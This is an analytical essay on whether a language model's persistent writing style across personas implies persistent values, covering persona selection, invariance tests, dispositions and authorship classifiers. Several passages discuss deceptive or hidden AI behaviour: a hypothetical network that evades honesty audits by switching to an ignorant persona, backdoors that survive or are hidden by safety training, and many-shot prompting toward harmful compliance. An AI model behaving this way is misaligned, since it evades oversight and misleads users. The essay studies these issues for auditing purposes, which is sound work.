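# From a persistent writing style to persistent values: an inference about language models

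## How one language model speaks as many characters

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. The same network can write as many different characters, often with the same recognizable habits of wording and formatting. Some people infer from these shared habits that the network's values or goals must also stay the same across characters. This inference depends on several premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

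Suppose someone asks a language model three times whether a captain may leave an injured sailor behind in port. Following instructions, it answers first as a pirate, then as a judge, and then as a villain. The pirate grumbles and takes the sailor along. The judge explains the captain's duty of care. The villain recommends leaving the man and keeping his wages. A classifier, a program trained to sort texts by their source, assigns all three answers to the same model.

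The trio is invented, but experiments have found similar results. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a simulated social network in which five models wrote as 43 characters. A classifier identified the right model for about nine in ten texts, even for characters missing from its training data. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports similar success with political analyses that models wrote in assigned roles.

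The classifier's result directly shows very little about what the model would do. The classifier found features that the three answers share and that other models' texts lack, but the answers recommend different things, and the villain's advice would leave a man stranded. People who infer persistent values from a persistent style tend to think of the model as something like an actor. An audience can recognize an actor's voice whether the part is a saint or a murderer, and it rightly assumes that the actor has one set of values throughout. Whether a language model resembles an actor in this respect depends on how it comes to have characters.

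### From text prediction to the Assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network receives the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article or a forum thread, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the continuation better. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, the system draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

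Predicting human writing well requires some model of the humans in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To predict that David will write a lukewarm reference, a network plausibly has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed the same thing in a simple artificial setting. He imagined an encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. When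 the network then wrote articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. Andreas could also choose which type of author the network imitated. When he set its initial state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

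One set of weights produced several writers with incompatible beliefs. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a network as a whole to hold a belief about a disputed statement, because the beliefs belong to the authors it models. But his toy authors differ only in what they believe and have no prose style, so the experiment cannot show whether they would all have shared a style.

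A network that has only been pre-trained can already serve as a rough assistant. Given a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps preceded by sample exchanges, it continues the Assistant's part. In post-training, developers use many such dialogues to adjust the weights, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pre-trained network. Post-training includes fine-tuning on a large scale, and researchers can fine-tune the finished model again on a narrow set of examples to see what else changes.

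Persona prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The operator describes a character in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The description can be as short as "You are {persona}", the line that *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) used with 22 personas. Roytburg and Ippolito gave each character a display name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts, all taken from Moltbook, a social platform whose users are AI agents.

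A prompt of either kind narrows the range of characters but leaves more than one possible. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chat system agrees to think of an object and reveals it at the end. If the player has the system generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never had a particular object stored. They argue that the system similarly maintains a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, and that each new line rules some of them out.

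### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and published their account in February 2026. They don't claim the ideas as their own, and credit Andreas, the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist, Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, and Byrnes. Their central claim is that a network learns during pre-training to simulate a large range of characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone using a chat model is mostly dealing with that character.

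The more formal statement in *The persona selection model* uses the language of probability. Pre-training leaves the network with a distribution over personas, and with it a set of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. It might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Each training example, made up of an input x and a reply y, then acts as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that reply gain weight, and those on which it would have replied otherwise lose weight. For a hypothesis h about the Assistant's character, this has the form of Bayes' rule:

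P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

The result is a new distribution over possible Assistants, and one can predict what a chat model will do by asking what the Assistant would do. For example, researchers trained a network to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered other questions as though it were living in the 19th century, claiming that the United States has 38 states. On this account, a writer who uses those names probably belongs to that period, so the training examples were evidence for a whole character.

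Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of the Bayesian view, in which training literally computes Bayes' rule, somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also allow the Assistant's character to vary between contexts, because information in the conversation narrows the distribution over characters further. A prompt with many examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests can make it comply with the next one, because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies. They leave open how much of a chat model's behavior the account explains. Most of the evidence they cite was already known, and an account that fits known results has weaker support than one that predicted them.

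On a strict reading of the persona selection model, there is no reason to expect a classifier to recognize the network when it plays the pirate, the judge and the villain. Marks and colleagues list writing style, along with goals and personality, among the things a network simulates when it plays a character, so a perfect mimic would change its style with each part. If the classifier can still identify the network, either the mimicry is imperfect or post-training has altered more than the Assistant, a possibility Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage". An imperfect mimic might get a character's wording wrong but its goals right, whereas leakage could give the villain the Assistant's values as well as its phrasing.

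### Facts about the network and facts about a persona

When people talk about "the model," they usually don't distinguish statements about the network, the one set of weights behind all the text, from statements about a persona. The inference from style to values moves between the two. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public version of the longer post, compares personas to Hamlet. It makes sense to discuss Hamlet's psychology although he is not real, and nobody thinks the printed page has his wishes.

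Shanahan and colleagues give an example of a fact about the network. Developers froze a network's weights before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and the network has no access to outside information. When asked for the reigning champions, its Assistant answers France, who won in 2018. Changing the character does not help, because no character the network plays can have learned the later result from training. A pirate might name Argentina by luck or because the prompt mentioned it, but the result would still be missing from the training data.

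David's wish for the job is a fact about a persona. The same network also writes Linda, who wants the job for herself. The story gives no way to tell which of them the network would like to see hired.

A writing style that persists across every character a model plays seems to be a property of the network. Whether values can also belong to the network is disputed. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and that "it is role-play all the way down". But their paper concerns networks after pre-training alone, and post-training might add some.

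Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of a language model's goal-directed behavior comes from the characters it plays. In what they call the operating system view, all of it does, and the network works like a neutral simulation engine. In the opposite view, named after the shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask, the network has goals of its own and plays characters to pursue them. In between, post-training might give the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and that mechanism could favor some outcome, such as keeping users engaged, that no single character has as a goal. Marks and colleagues say they do not know which view is right.

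The dispute affects what a fingerprint could reveal. If the network is a neutral engine, its verbal habits may be only quirks of the engine, unrelated to what a given character wants. If the network has hidden goals, they would persist across characters, but they could differ from the values that the judge or the Assistant expresses, and it is not obvious why frequent use of certain phrases would reveal them.

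### Fingerprints and dispositions

Informally, a stylistic fingerprint is a pattern in word choice, syntax or formatting that identifies which model wrote a text. Developers don't need to add these patterns deliberately. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes work by Sun and colleagues, who found that word choice, formatting conventions and patterns of meaning all help to tell commercial models apart. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation, one model favored "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures", while another tended to use "alright listen". A third stood out for using "merkle root" and "audit trail", which reflect its choice of subject as much as its style.

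That last case is a reason to keep the definition narrow. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) includes behavioral evidence among the signals that identify a model, alongside vocabulary and writing style. This is sensible for identifying models, but if the fingerprint already includes behavior, an argument from a persistent fingerprint to persistent behavior assumes part of its conclusion.

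Even a narrowly defined fingerprint can change with the conversation. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a model that takes over a conversation from another model picks up the other's fingerprint, because it imitates the style of the earlier turns. This makes the classifier more likely to miss the switch, even though the model's weights have not changed.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. The term covers values, goals and propensities, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a poison, or to lie when an honest report would look bad. A single text can't establish a disposition as it can a turn of phrase, because a disposition concerns what would happen across many situations, most of which never arise. When a model writes a villain's threat because a writer asked for a villain, the threat doesn't amount to a tendency to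 harm anyone. But a model that can send email or run programs while playing the villain can have real effects. Shanahan and colleagues observe that the difference between playing an agent and being one then begins to look moot.

### What an auditor could skip

The inference matters in practice because testing dispositions takes a lot of work. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in m situations needs only m tests on the Assistant if the model's dispositions are the same for every persona, but needs m tests for each of n personas if they vary. There is no natural limit on n, since anyone can write a new character in one sentence and a long conversation can shift the character without anyone intending it. Detecting a fingerprint takes only text and a classifier, so if a fingerprint were a reliable sign of constant values, the auditor could skip most of these tests.

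If it is not a reliable sign, an auditor who certifies the Assistant still knows little about the villain. The same uncertainty affects the training methods that are supposed to make models safe. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how three of these methods shape the choice of persona. Its answers depend partly on how much of the model's behavior the persona explains.

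Checking every persona for honesty might still not reveal that a model misleads users. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that has learned to play two characters, Alice, who knows about events through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob sincerely denies knowing about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked, so both would pass an honesty test even though the user is misled. An auditor would find the problem only by testing what makes the network switch between them.

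## What it takes for a style or a disposition to be invariant

To claim that a style "persists" across characters is to claim that some quantity stays about the same when the character changes. For style, a suitable quantity is the rate of a feature. Someone can count how often a network uses a certain construction per 1,000 words when it writes as the judge, then count again when it writes as the pirate on the same topics. If r(p) is the rate under persona p, the network shows stylistic invariance for that feature, within a margin δ, when

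|r(p) − r(q)| ≤ δ for any two personas p and q in the set tested.

For a disposition, the quantity is the probability of an act in a given situation. If Pr(a | s, p) is the probability that the network does a in situation s while it plays persona p, dispositional invariance within a margin ε means that

|Pr(a | s, p) − Pr(a | s, q)| ≤ ε for every situation s and any two personas p and q in the sets tested.

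Suppose the judge tells 1 captain in 100 to leave the injured sailor behind and the villain tells 60 in 100. The gap of 59 percentage points is larger than any sensible margin. But the same network might count as invariant if the only personas tested were the judge and a schoolteacher. A claim of invariance therefore means little unless it specifies the personas, the situations and the margin.

The choice of situations can hide a real difference. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a system that has to pick the pot with more money but also has a preference for red or blue. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, it can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly. In their model the system has a position θ on a scale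 of preference, and each task tolerates a range of positions. When only too much red can do harm, the probability of a correct choice reduces to

Pr(correct) = σ(a(b − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here b is the position at which the system is right half the time, and a sets how sharply its success rate falls around that position. Suppose two personas have positions of 0 and 1, and a is 2. On a task with b = 0.5, the first is right 73% of the time and the second 27%. On an easier task with b = 4, both are right more than 99% of the time. An auditor who used only the easier task would report invariance, even though the personas' positions still differ by 1.

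Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn against summarizing a propensity as a single average rate, because the average depends on which situations the test includes. Their definition of a propensity covers both stylistic preferences and value alignment, so the inference from style to values needs a narrower definition.

### Setting the margin

A test that finds no significant difference between two personas doesn't show that they behave alike. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure that can support that claim. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one in each direction, to rule out a difference that large. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* points out that this procedure can show that any remaining difference is too small to matter in practice, but can't prove that the difference is exactly zero.

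With few trials, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two personas behave alike. Suppose the judge gives harmful advice in 2 of 20 conversations and the pirate in 5 of 20. The gap is 15 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −4 to 34. The difference isn't significant, but the pirate could still be more than 30 points worse. If both personas actually gave harmful advice 10% of the time, an auditor would need roughly 600 conversations with each for an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than 5 points. Inferring values from style is attractive because it would avoid this testing.

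*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, though it compares models rather than personas. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points. Its stated reason is that the models being compared are 30 to 48 points from the next group, so a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice among them.

The same margin would work badly for rare and serious acts. A network that explains how to make a poison in 0.1% of attempts as the Assistant and 4% as the villain would pass, though the villain is forty times as likely to help. For such acts, it makes more sense to limit the ratio than the difference. Style raises the same problem, because a drop from 4 uses per 1,000 words to 1 is small in absolute terms but large in proportion.

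### A recognizable style can still change

A classifier can recognize a model even when its style changes a lot. In the following invented example, two models use the same construction at different rates under three personas.

| Persona | Model A, uses per 1,000 words | Model B, uses per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 12 | 10 |
| Judge | 8 | 6 |
| Villain | 4 | 2 |

Model A uses the construction more often than model B whenever both play the same character, so anyone with enough text and the name of the persona could tell them apart. But A's own rate falls by two thirds between the pirate and the villain, so this feature isn't invariant on any reasonable margin. The models are identifiable because a gap remains between their rates, even though both rates change with the persona.

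Someone who doesn't know the persona would have a harder time. No single cutoff on the rate sorts more than four of the six cells correctly, since A as the villain uses the construction less than B does as the judge. A classifier could still succeed by inferring the persona from the rest of the text, or by using other features that vary less across personas. Its accuracy alone wouldn't show which it had done.

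Personality psychologists have separate names for the two properties. *Changing or stable?*, an article on adolescents and social media, distinguishes rank-order stability, in which people keep their places relative to one another, from mean-level change, in which the group's average shifts. In the invented table, the rank order stays the same while the mean of the two models drops from 11 to 3.

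Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your role!*, measured the rank-order stability of the values that language models express. They had models answer a standard 40-item questionnaire as characters such as Gandalf, after short conversations about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess. They tested whether a character who valued tradition more than another character did after one conversation still did so after the next. They also measured ipsative stability, which is whether each character keeps its own values in the same order. On fictional characters, the most stable of the 21 models reached a rank-order correlation of only 0.43, where 1 is perfect, though the models date from 2023 and early 2024. Both measures use ranks, so neither would change if every score fell by the same amount.

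How closely a feature of style follows the persona depends on the model and the feature. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) had eight models write three self-introductions for each of many personas, and calculated the share of variation that came from differences between personas rather than chance differences between samples. For first-person pronouns, the share was 68% in Qwen3-4B and 13% in MiniMax-M2-Her. For hedging words, it was 41% and 16%. These shares don't measure how much the features changed, and self-introductions probably exaggerate the change, because a shy persona and a boastful one have different things to report. Still, some common features of style clearly follow the persona.

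The next table, also invented, removes this complication. Each model's style is perfectly invariant, and the rate of harmful choices depends only on the persona.

| Persona | Construction, model A | Construction, model B | Harmful choice, model A | Harmful choice, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 12 | 4 | 1% | 1% |
| Pirate | 12 | 4 | 10% | 10% |
| Villain | 12 | 4 | 60% | 60% |

Suppose a model writes in the same style under every persona, but its harmful choices depend on the persona. With enough text, a classifier could identify the model every time, but that wouldn't help predict harm. An auditor would do better to find out which persona is speaking than which model. It is just as easy to imagine a model whose style changes with every persona while its harmful choices stay the same.

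Some measured results look like the right-hand side of this table. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave several models personas of differing intensity and scored how strongly the persona showed. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reports and 89.5% in observers' ratings, while the choice of model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6%. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), which used situational judgment tests, the persona explained only about 3.7% of the variance in responses and the scenario about 39%. The persona effect was still statistically reliable, and the paper treats the 3.7% as a lower bound because its analysis left out interactions between persona and scenario.

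The two results are compatible. *Stable Personas* scored the trait that its personas were instructed to display, so a large persona effect was almost guaranteed. *Measure what Matters* varied the scenarios, so something other than the persona could also affect behavior. Neither result shows how much personas change behavior in general, so neither can replace a test with the personas and situations an auditor cares about.

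### When a persona hides a value

A defender of persistent values could accept the second table and still deny that any value has changed. They could argue that the network keeps its aversion to harm when it plays the villain, and that the persona merely prevents the aversion from showing.

Philosophers have studied dispositions that exist without showing. On the simplest account, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis. A glass wrapped in packing material seems to be a counterexample, because it is still fragile but wouldn't break if someone struck it. The packing masks the disposition. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the case of a poison that remains deadly even though it wouldn't kill a person who takes the antidote.

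A mask differs from what philosophers call a fink, which changes the disposition itself. For example, a device might cut the current in a live wire whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so that the wire is live only until it is tested. A mimic produces the effect of a disposition that the object lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it will end up in pieces if someone who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears that sound.

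All three have counterparts in a network that plays the villain. The persona could mask an aversion to harm that the network still has. It could switch the aversion off while the prompt lasts, as a fink would. Or the cruelty could be mimicry, with the network writing cruel lines only because a user asked for them. These accounts can predict exactly the same text from the villain but different behavior from the network elsewhere.

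In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis tried to repair the simple analysis. On his account, roughly, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, if the object kept it, would combine with the conditions to cause the effect. This handles the wire, but Schlosser notes in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that it doesn't handle masks, because the wrapped glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break.

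The network's weights stay the same whatever persona it plays, so it retains both the property that produces the Assistant's refusals and the property that produces the villain's advice. On Lewis's account, it therefore has a disposition to refuse when it answers as the Assistant and another to give harmful advice when it answers as the villain. The constancy of the weights gives the defender no reason to call the first disposition the network's real value and the second a disguise.

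Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, would describe the glass in a similar way. They deny that the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck, but say it is disposed to break when struck without its packing. Described this way, the network has different dispositions under different prompts, but no hidden value.

On another account, by Manley and Wasserman, an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the cases in which something strikes it, whether or not it is packed. On this view, a network could be averse to harm on the whole even if its villain persona isn't. In the second table, weighting the three personas equally gives an average harm rate of about 24%. If the judge does 98% of the talking and the others 1% each, the average is about 1.7%. The encyclopedia notes that it is hard to find a non-arbitrary way to weight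 the cases. A low average that results from villains being rare also doesn't protect someone who is talking to one.

The defender still needs a way to show that the villain persona masks a value. We can check whether packing masks a glass's fragility by removing the packing and striking the glass. Removing the villain prompt brings back the Assistant, but both sides expect the Assistant to refuse, so its refusals don't show which side is right. If the defender says only that the value would show unless the persona prevented it, no result could count against the claim. Philosophers have raised the same objection to analyses that say a fragile thing breaks when struck "other things being equal".

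The defender can make this reply testable by naming, before the test, a situation in which the value would show in the villain's behavior. For example, the defender could predict that the villain will urge the captain to abandon the sailor in a story but will refuse to send a real order to sail when it has a working email tool. The auditor would then give the tool to both the villain and the Assistant and compare how often they refuse. This tests dispositional invariance over a narrower set of situations. If the villain sends the order, the defender can name another situation, but each failed prediction leaves fewer situations in which the hidden value could affect behavior.

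Networks can have hidden dispositions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers gave networks backdoors, training them to show a behavior only after a trigger. The behavior survived later safety training, and one form of that training could teach a network to hide the behavior instead of removing it. The researchers could establish this because they had planted the trigger and knew when the behavior would appear.

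The same paper proposes a test for cases where nobody knows the trigger. Researchers disturb the system for some time, stop, and measure whether the old behavior returns in situations that don't repeat the original prompt or reward cue. The test also requires a control system that behaves identically under evaluation but acquired the behavior another way, such as through prompting instead of training. For the villain, the test would be to end a long villainous conversation without reintroducing the Assistant and see which values return.

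### A system that misleads although no persona lies

In Marks and colleagues' example of two characters, Alice and Bob, the network switches to the less informed Bob whenever the 2024 Olympics come up. Neither character ever asserts something it believes to be false, so the disposition to lie is exactly the same in both. The example shows that perfect dispositional invariance can coexist with deception.

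What the user gets also depends on which character the network selects:

Pr(a | s) = Σₚ Pr(p | s) · Pr(a | s, p).

The first factor is the probability of selecting persona p in situation s, and the second is the probability that this persona does a. For example, if s is a question about the 2024 Olympics and a is denying knowledge of them, Alice does a with probability 0 and Bob with probability 1. The network always selects Bob in this situation, so the system always denies knowing about the Olympics. On most other topics, the network selects Alice and the system answers well.

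Dispositional invariance concerns only the second factor. To measure that factor, an auditor sets the persona and varies it deliberately, which removes the source of the deception because the network no longer selects the persona. To detect the deception, the auditor has to let the network select the persona and look for a pattern that fits neither character. For example, a system might describe other events of 2024 in detail but seem to have no information about that year's Olympics. Bob wouldn't know about those other events, and Alice would know about the Olympics.

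The case also resembles the wire that goes dead when touched. The system has the knowledge until someone asks for it, and the question triggers the change. But the device that shuts off the wire is separate from it, whereas the switch from Alice to Bob happens inside the network. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition if something inside the object would remove that disposition when tested. Choi thinks it cannot, though several others have criticized his view. On his view, the system as a whole has no disposition to answer questions about the Olympics, even though it contains a character who could answer them.

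Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that picks the character a router and describe three limits on it. It is simple compared with the characters it picks. It may not work in situations unlike those of post-training, so its effective goal should be fairly predictable from what developers trained for. And whatever the router does, the output at any moment is still some character's behavior. These limits make a router less alarming than a hidden agent with its own plans, but no easier to find by questioning characters one at a time.

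### The argument in numbered premises

With these definitions, the inference from style to values can be stated as an argument:

1. The stylistic fingerprint persists across personas.
2. Whatever persists across personas belongs to the network.
3. The fingerprint and the dispositions have a common source in training.
4. Effects of a common source persist together.

Therefore, the dispositions persist across personas.

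The argument is deductively valid, and its conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 2 adds that what persists belongs to the network itself, which matters to anyone who wants to talk about the model's "real" values. The conclusion has to cover all the dispositions of interest, because an auditor who knew only that some persist would still have to find out which ones.

Premise 1 could mean that a classifier can still identify the network or that the fingerprint stays the same. Attribution experiments directly support the first reading, but premise 4 depends on the second. In the first invented table, the classifier still identifies the network even though the rate falls by two thirds. Limiting premise 1 to invariant features would repair it, but it would then cover less of what the classifier uses.

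Premise 2 is doubtful because a trait that appears in every character might belong to the Assistant persona, rather than to the underlying model, and carry over into the other characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that personas themselves have stable beliefs, values and traits, and that philosophers who ask where a model's mind is have paid them too little attention.

In one of Marks and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless probability exercise, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Although it was writing the user's words, the network continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the same network before post-training gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues see three possible explanations. The network itself may have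 taken on the preference for the harmless task, it may have learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes. All three would explain why the preference appears outside the Assistant's lines, but the preference is clearly the network's own only under the first.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because two things with a common source can differ in how well they persist through later changes. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, set out in The Brains Blog's *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, separates whether X causes Y, which is a yes-or-no matter, from how well that causal relation holds up when other conditions change, which is a matter of degree. A shot through the heart at close range would have killed the victim in almost any weather. A sheet of paper dropped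 from a tall building would have landed somewhere else if the wind or the traffic had been slightly different.

One cause can have both invariant effects and effects that depend on context. A boarding school may give a pupil an accent and a habit of standing up when a teacher enters the room. When he goes home for the holidays, he keeps the accent but not the habit. Similarly, a single post-training run could teach a network a sentence rhythm that it uses for every character and a rule of refusal that it follows only as the Assistant. Premise 3 would be true of that network, but the conclusion would be false. One such network would refute premise 4 as a universal claim.

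The probabilistic version of the argument replaces premise 4 with the weaker claim that effects of a common source tend to persist together. Its conclusion is only that a persistent fingerprint makes persistent dispositions more likely, or Pr(D | F) > Pr(D), where F stands for a persistent fingerprint and D for persistent dispositions. A few counterexamples can't refute this, and estimating the size of the increase takes a separate calculation.

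But even the weaker claim needs more than a common source. Imagine 100 models, each of which got both its style and its dispositions from a single training run. The fingerprint persists in 90 of them, the dispositions in 40, and both in 36. The dispositions therefore persist in 40% of the models with a persistent fingerprint (36 of 90), the same share as among all 100. Premise 3 holds for every model, but a persistent fingerprint is no evidence that a model's dispositions persist.

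The fingerprint would become evidence of persistent values if models differed in something that affects the persistence of both style and values, which might include the strength of persona leakage. The stronger a network's leakage, the more it would tend to carry both the Assistant's phrasing and its refusals into the villain's lines. Premise 3 could be true whether or not models differ in this way.

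## Whether the fingerprint survives a change of persona

Source attribution means identifying which model wrote a text. Researchers collect texts from several candidate models, train a classifier on most of the texts, and have it sort the rest by model. If it does much better than guessing, the models' texts differ systematically. To find out whether the difference survives a change of persona, researchers also have to vary the characters the models play, and only some studies do this.

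### How a classifier recognizes a model

A classifier works on numbers, so each text first has to become a list of them. A simple method counts words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. Common terms say little about who wrote a text, so researchers usually give more weight to rare ones. In the standard scheme, TF-IDF, the weight of a term t in a text d is

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) · log(N / df(t)).

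Here tf(t, d) is how often the term t occurs in the text d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df(t) is the number of texts that contain the term. A term that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero. Another method uses a neural network to turn the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.

The classifier then learns how strongly each feature points to each candidate. In logistic regression, a common choice, the probability that model k wrote a text with features x is

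P(k | x) = exp(βₖ · x) / Σⱼ exp(βⱼ · x).

Training adjusts the coefficients β to give a high probability to the model that wrote each training text. If one model uses "beautifully captures" far more than the others, that phrase gets a large positive coefficient for that model.

The test texts should answer prompts that the classifier hasn't seen. Otherwise it could learn what each model tends to say about, for example, the minimum wage, and recognize the same points in the test texts. For the same reason, a test of personas should include characters that were absent from the training texts.

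Accuracy also depends on the list of candidate models. The classifier normally has to choose one of them, so random guessing is right 20% of the time with five equally common models and 12.5% with eight.

### What editing leaves of the fingerprint

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned text-embedding models to distinguish responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of held-out responses. Much of the signal came from how often each model used particular words. But the classifier could still identify the models after another language model had rewritten, translated or summarized their responses. Translation replaces the original wording, so part of the signal must have come from the content, such as which points a model made.

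Modarres and colleagues measured how much of the signal remains as more of the wording disappears. They took one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts. They put all the answers to a given prompt in the same set, either training or test, and then edited the answers in stages. "Stripping" in the table below means cutting words from the beginning and end, removing the formatting, lowercasing the text, and deleting punctuation, symbols and emojis. The figures are the percentage of answers that a logistic regression assigned to the right model.

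| Text | Length and layout | Grammar and vocabulary statistics | Words and letter strings | Embedding | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52 | 61 | 80 | 66 | 81 |
| Stripped | 26 | 50 | 68 | 51 | 67 |
| Paraphrased in full | 48 | 53 | 68 | 58 | 72 |
| Paraphrased and stripped | 23 | 42 | 54 | 42 | 56 |

The features in the first column, which Modarres and colleagues call "behavioral", include the number of headings and the use of commas. They don't include refusing, lying or other acts that would count as dispositions here. These features lose most of their value when the formatting is removed. Word choice remains more useful, and even after the text is fully paraphrased and stripped of formatting, the combined classifier is right more than four times as often as chance.

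The 81% for original text is lower than the 97.1% that Sun and colleagues reported earlier, but the two studies used different models, prompts and classifiers, and one had eight candidates while the other had five. The difference therefore doesn't mean that fingerprints have faded.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The combined classifier was right 61% of the time when choosing between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 3.1 70B and the later Llama 4 Maverick, it was right 72% of the time. Modarres and colleagues also tested three pairs in which a smaller model had learned from a larger one, and accuracy ranged from 75% to over 99%. Much of a model's fingerprint may therefore be shared across its model family. If two sizes of Llama write almost alike but differ in what they will agree to do, readers can't tell from the style which set of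 dispositions a text comes from.

These experiments changed the models, the prompts, the languages and the text itself. A persona prompt acts before the model writes anything, so it can change the content of an answer as well as the wording, whereas paraphrasing a finished answer only removes some of its wording.

### The same models as many characters

Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated social network is the most direct test of a change of persona. Each character ran on different models across the simulations, so a classifier couldn't identify the model just by recognizing the character. The collection has 145,090 posts and comments. Using TF-IDF features and logistic regression, they identified the model for 92% of texts, and for 90% when the test characters were all new to the classifier. Another classifier, trained to identify which of 43 characters wrote a text, was right 32.6% of the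 time, compared with 2.3% for guessing.

| Model | Model identified, characters seen in training | Model identified, new characters | Character identified from this model's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 97% | 34% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 94% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 87% | 22% |
| Magistral-Small | 88% | 85% | 43% |
| GLM-4-32B | 85% | 84% | 31% |

The table doesn't show that a model is harder to recognize when its characters are more distinct. Gemma's characters were the easiest to tell apart and Qwen's the hardest, yet Gemma was one of the two easiest models to identify, and the classifier missed Qwen more often. The classifier's accuracy on new characters did fall the most for Gemma, but only by four points.

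Some of the 92% comes from each model's choice of subject, so Roytburg and Ippolito repeated the test with an embedding built to represent style rather than topic. They applied it to everything an agent posted in a run. With new characters, it still identified the model for 74% of agents. It identified the character for only 22%, compared with 83% for a general-purpose embedding. In this simulation, an agent's writing style reflected its model, while its character showed mainly in what it wrote about.

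All 43 characters are AI agents that write posts and comments for other agents, so they vary less than a pirate, a judge and a villain would. The models are open-weight and have 20 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones. The 90% accuracy on new characters of this kind may not hold for a character who writes sonnets or speaks in dialect.

Roytburg and Ippolito also found that the same character received an average of 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral-Small. In simulations with four models, the choice of model accounted for 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and the character for 5.6%. Comment counts measure how other agents reacted to a text, so this difference is not direct evidence of a trait that stays with the model. Once the analysis included the length and style of the posts, the choice of model explained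 almost no additional variation.

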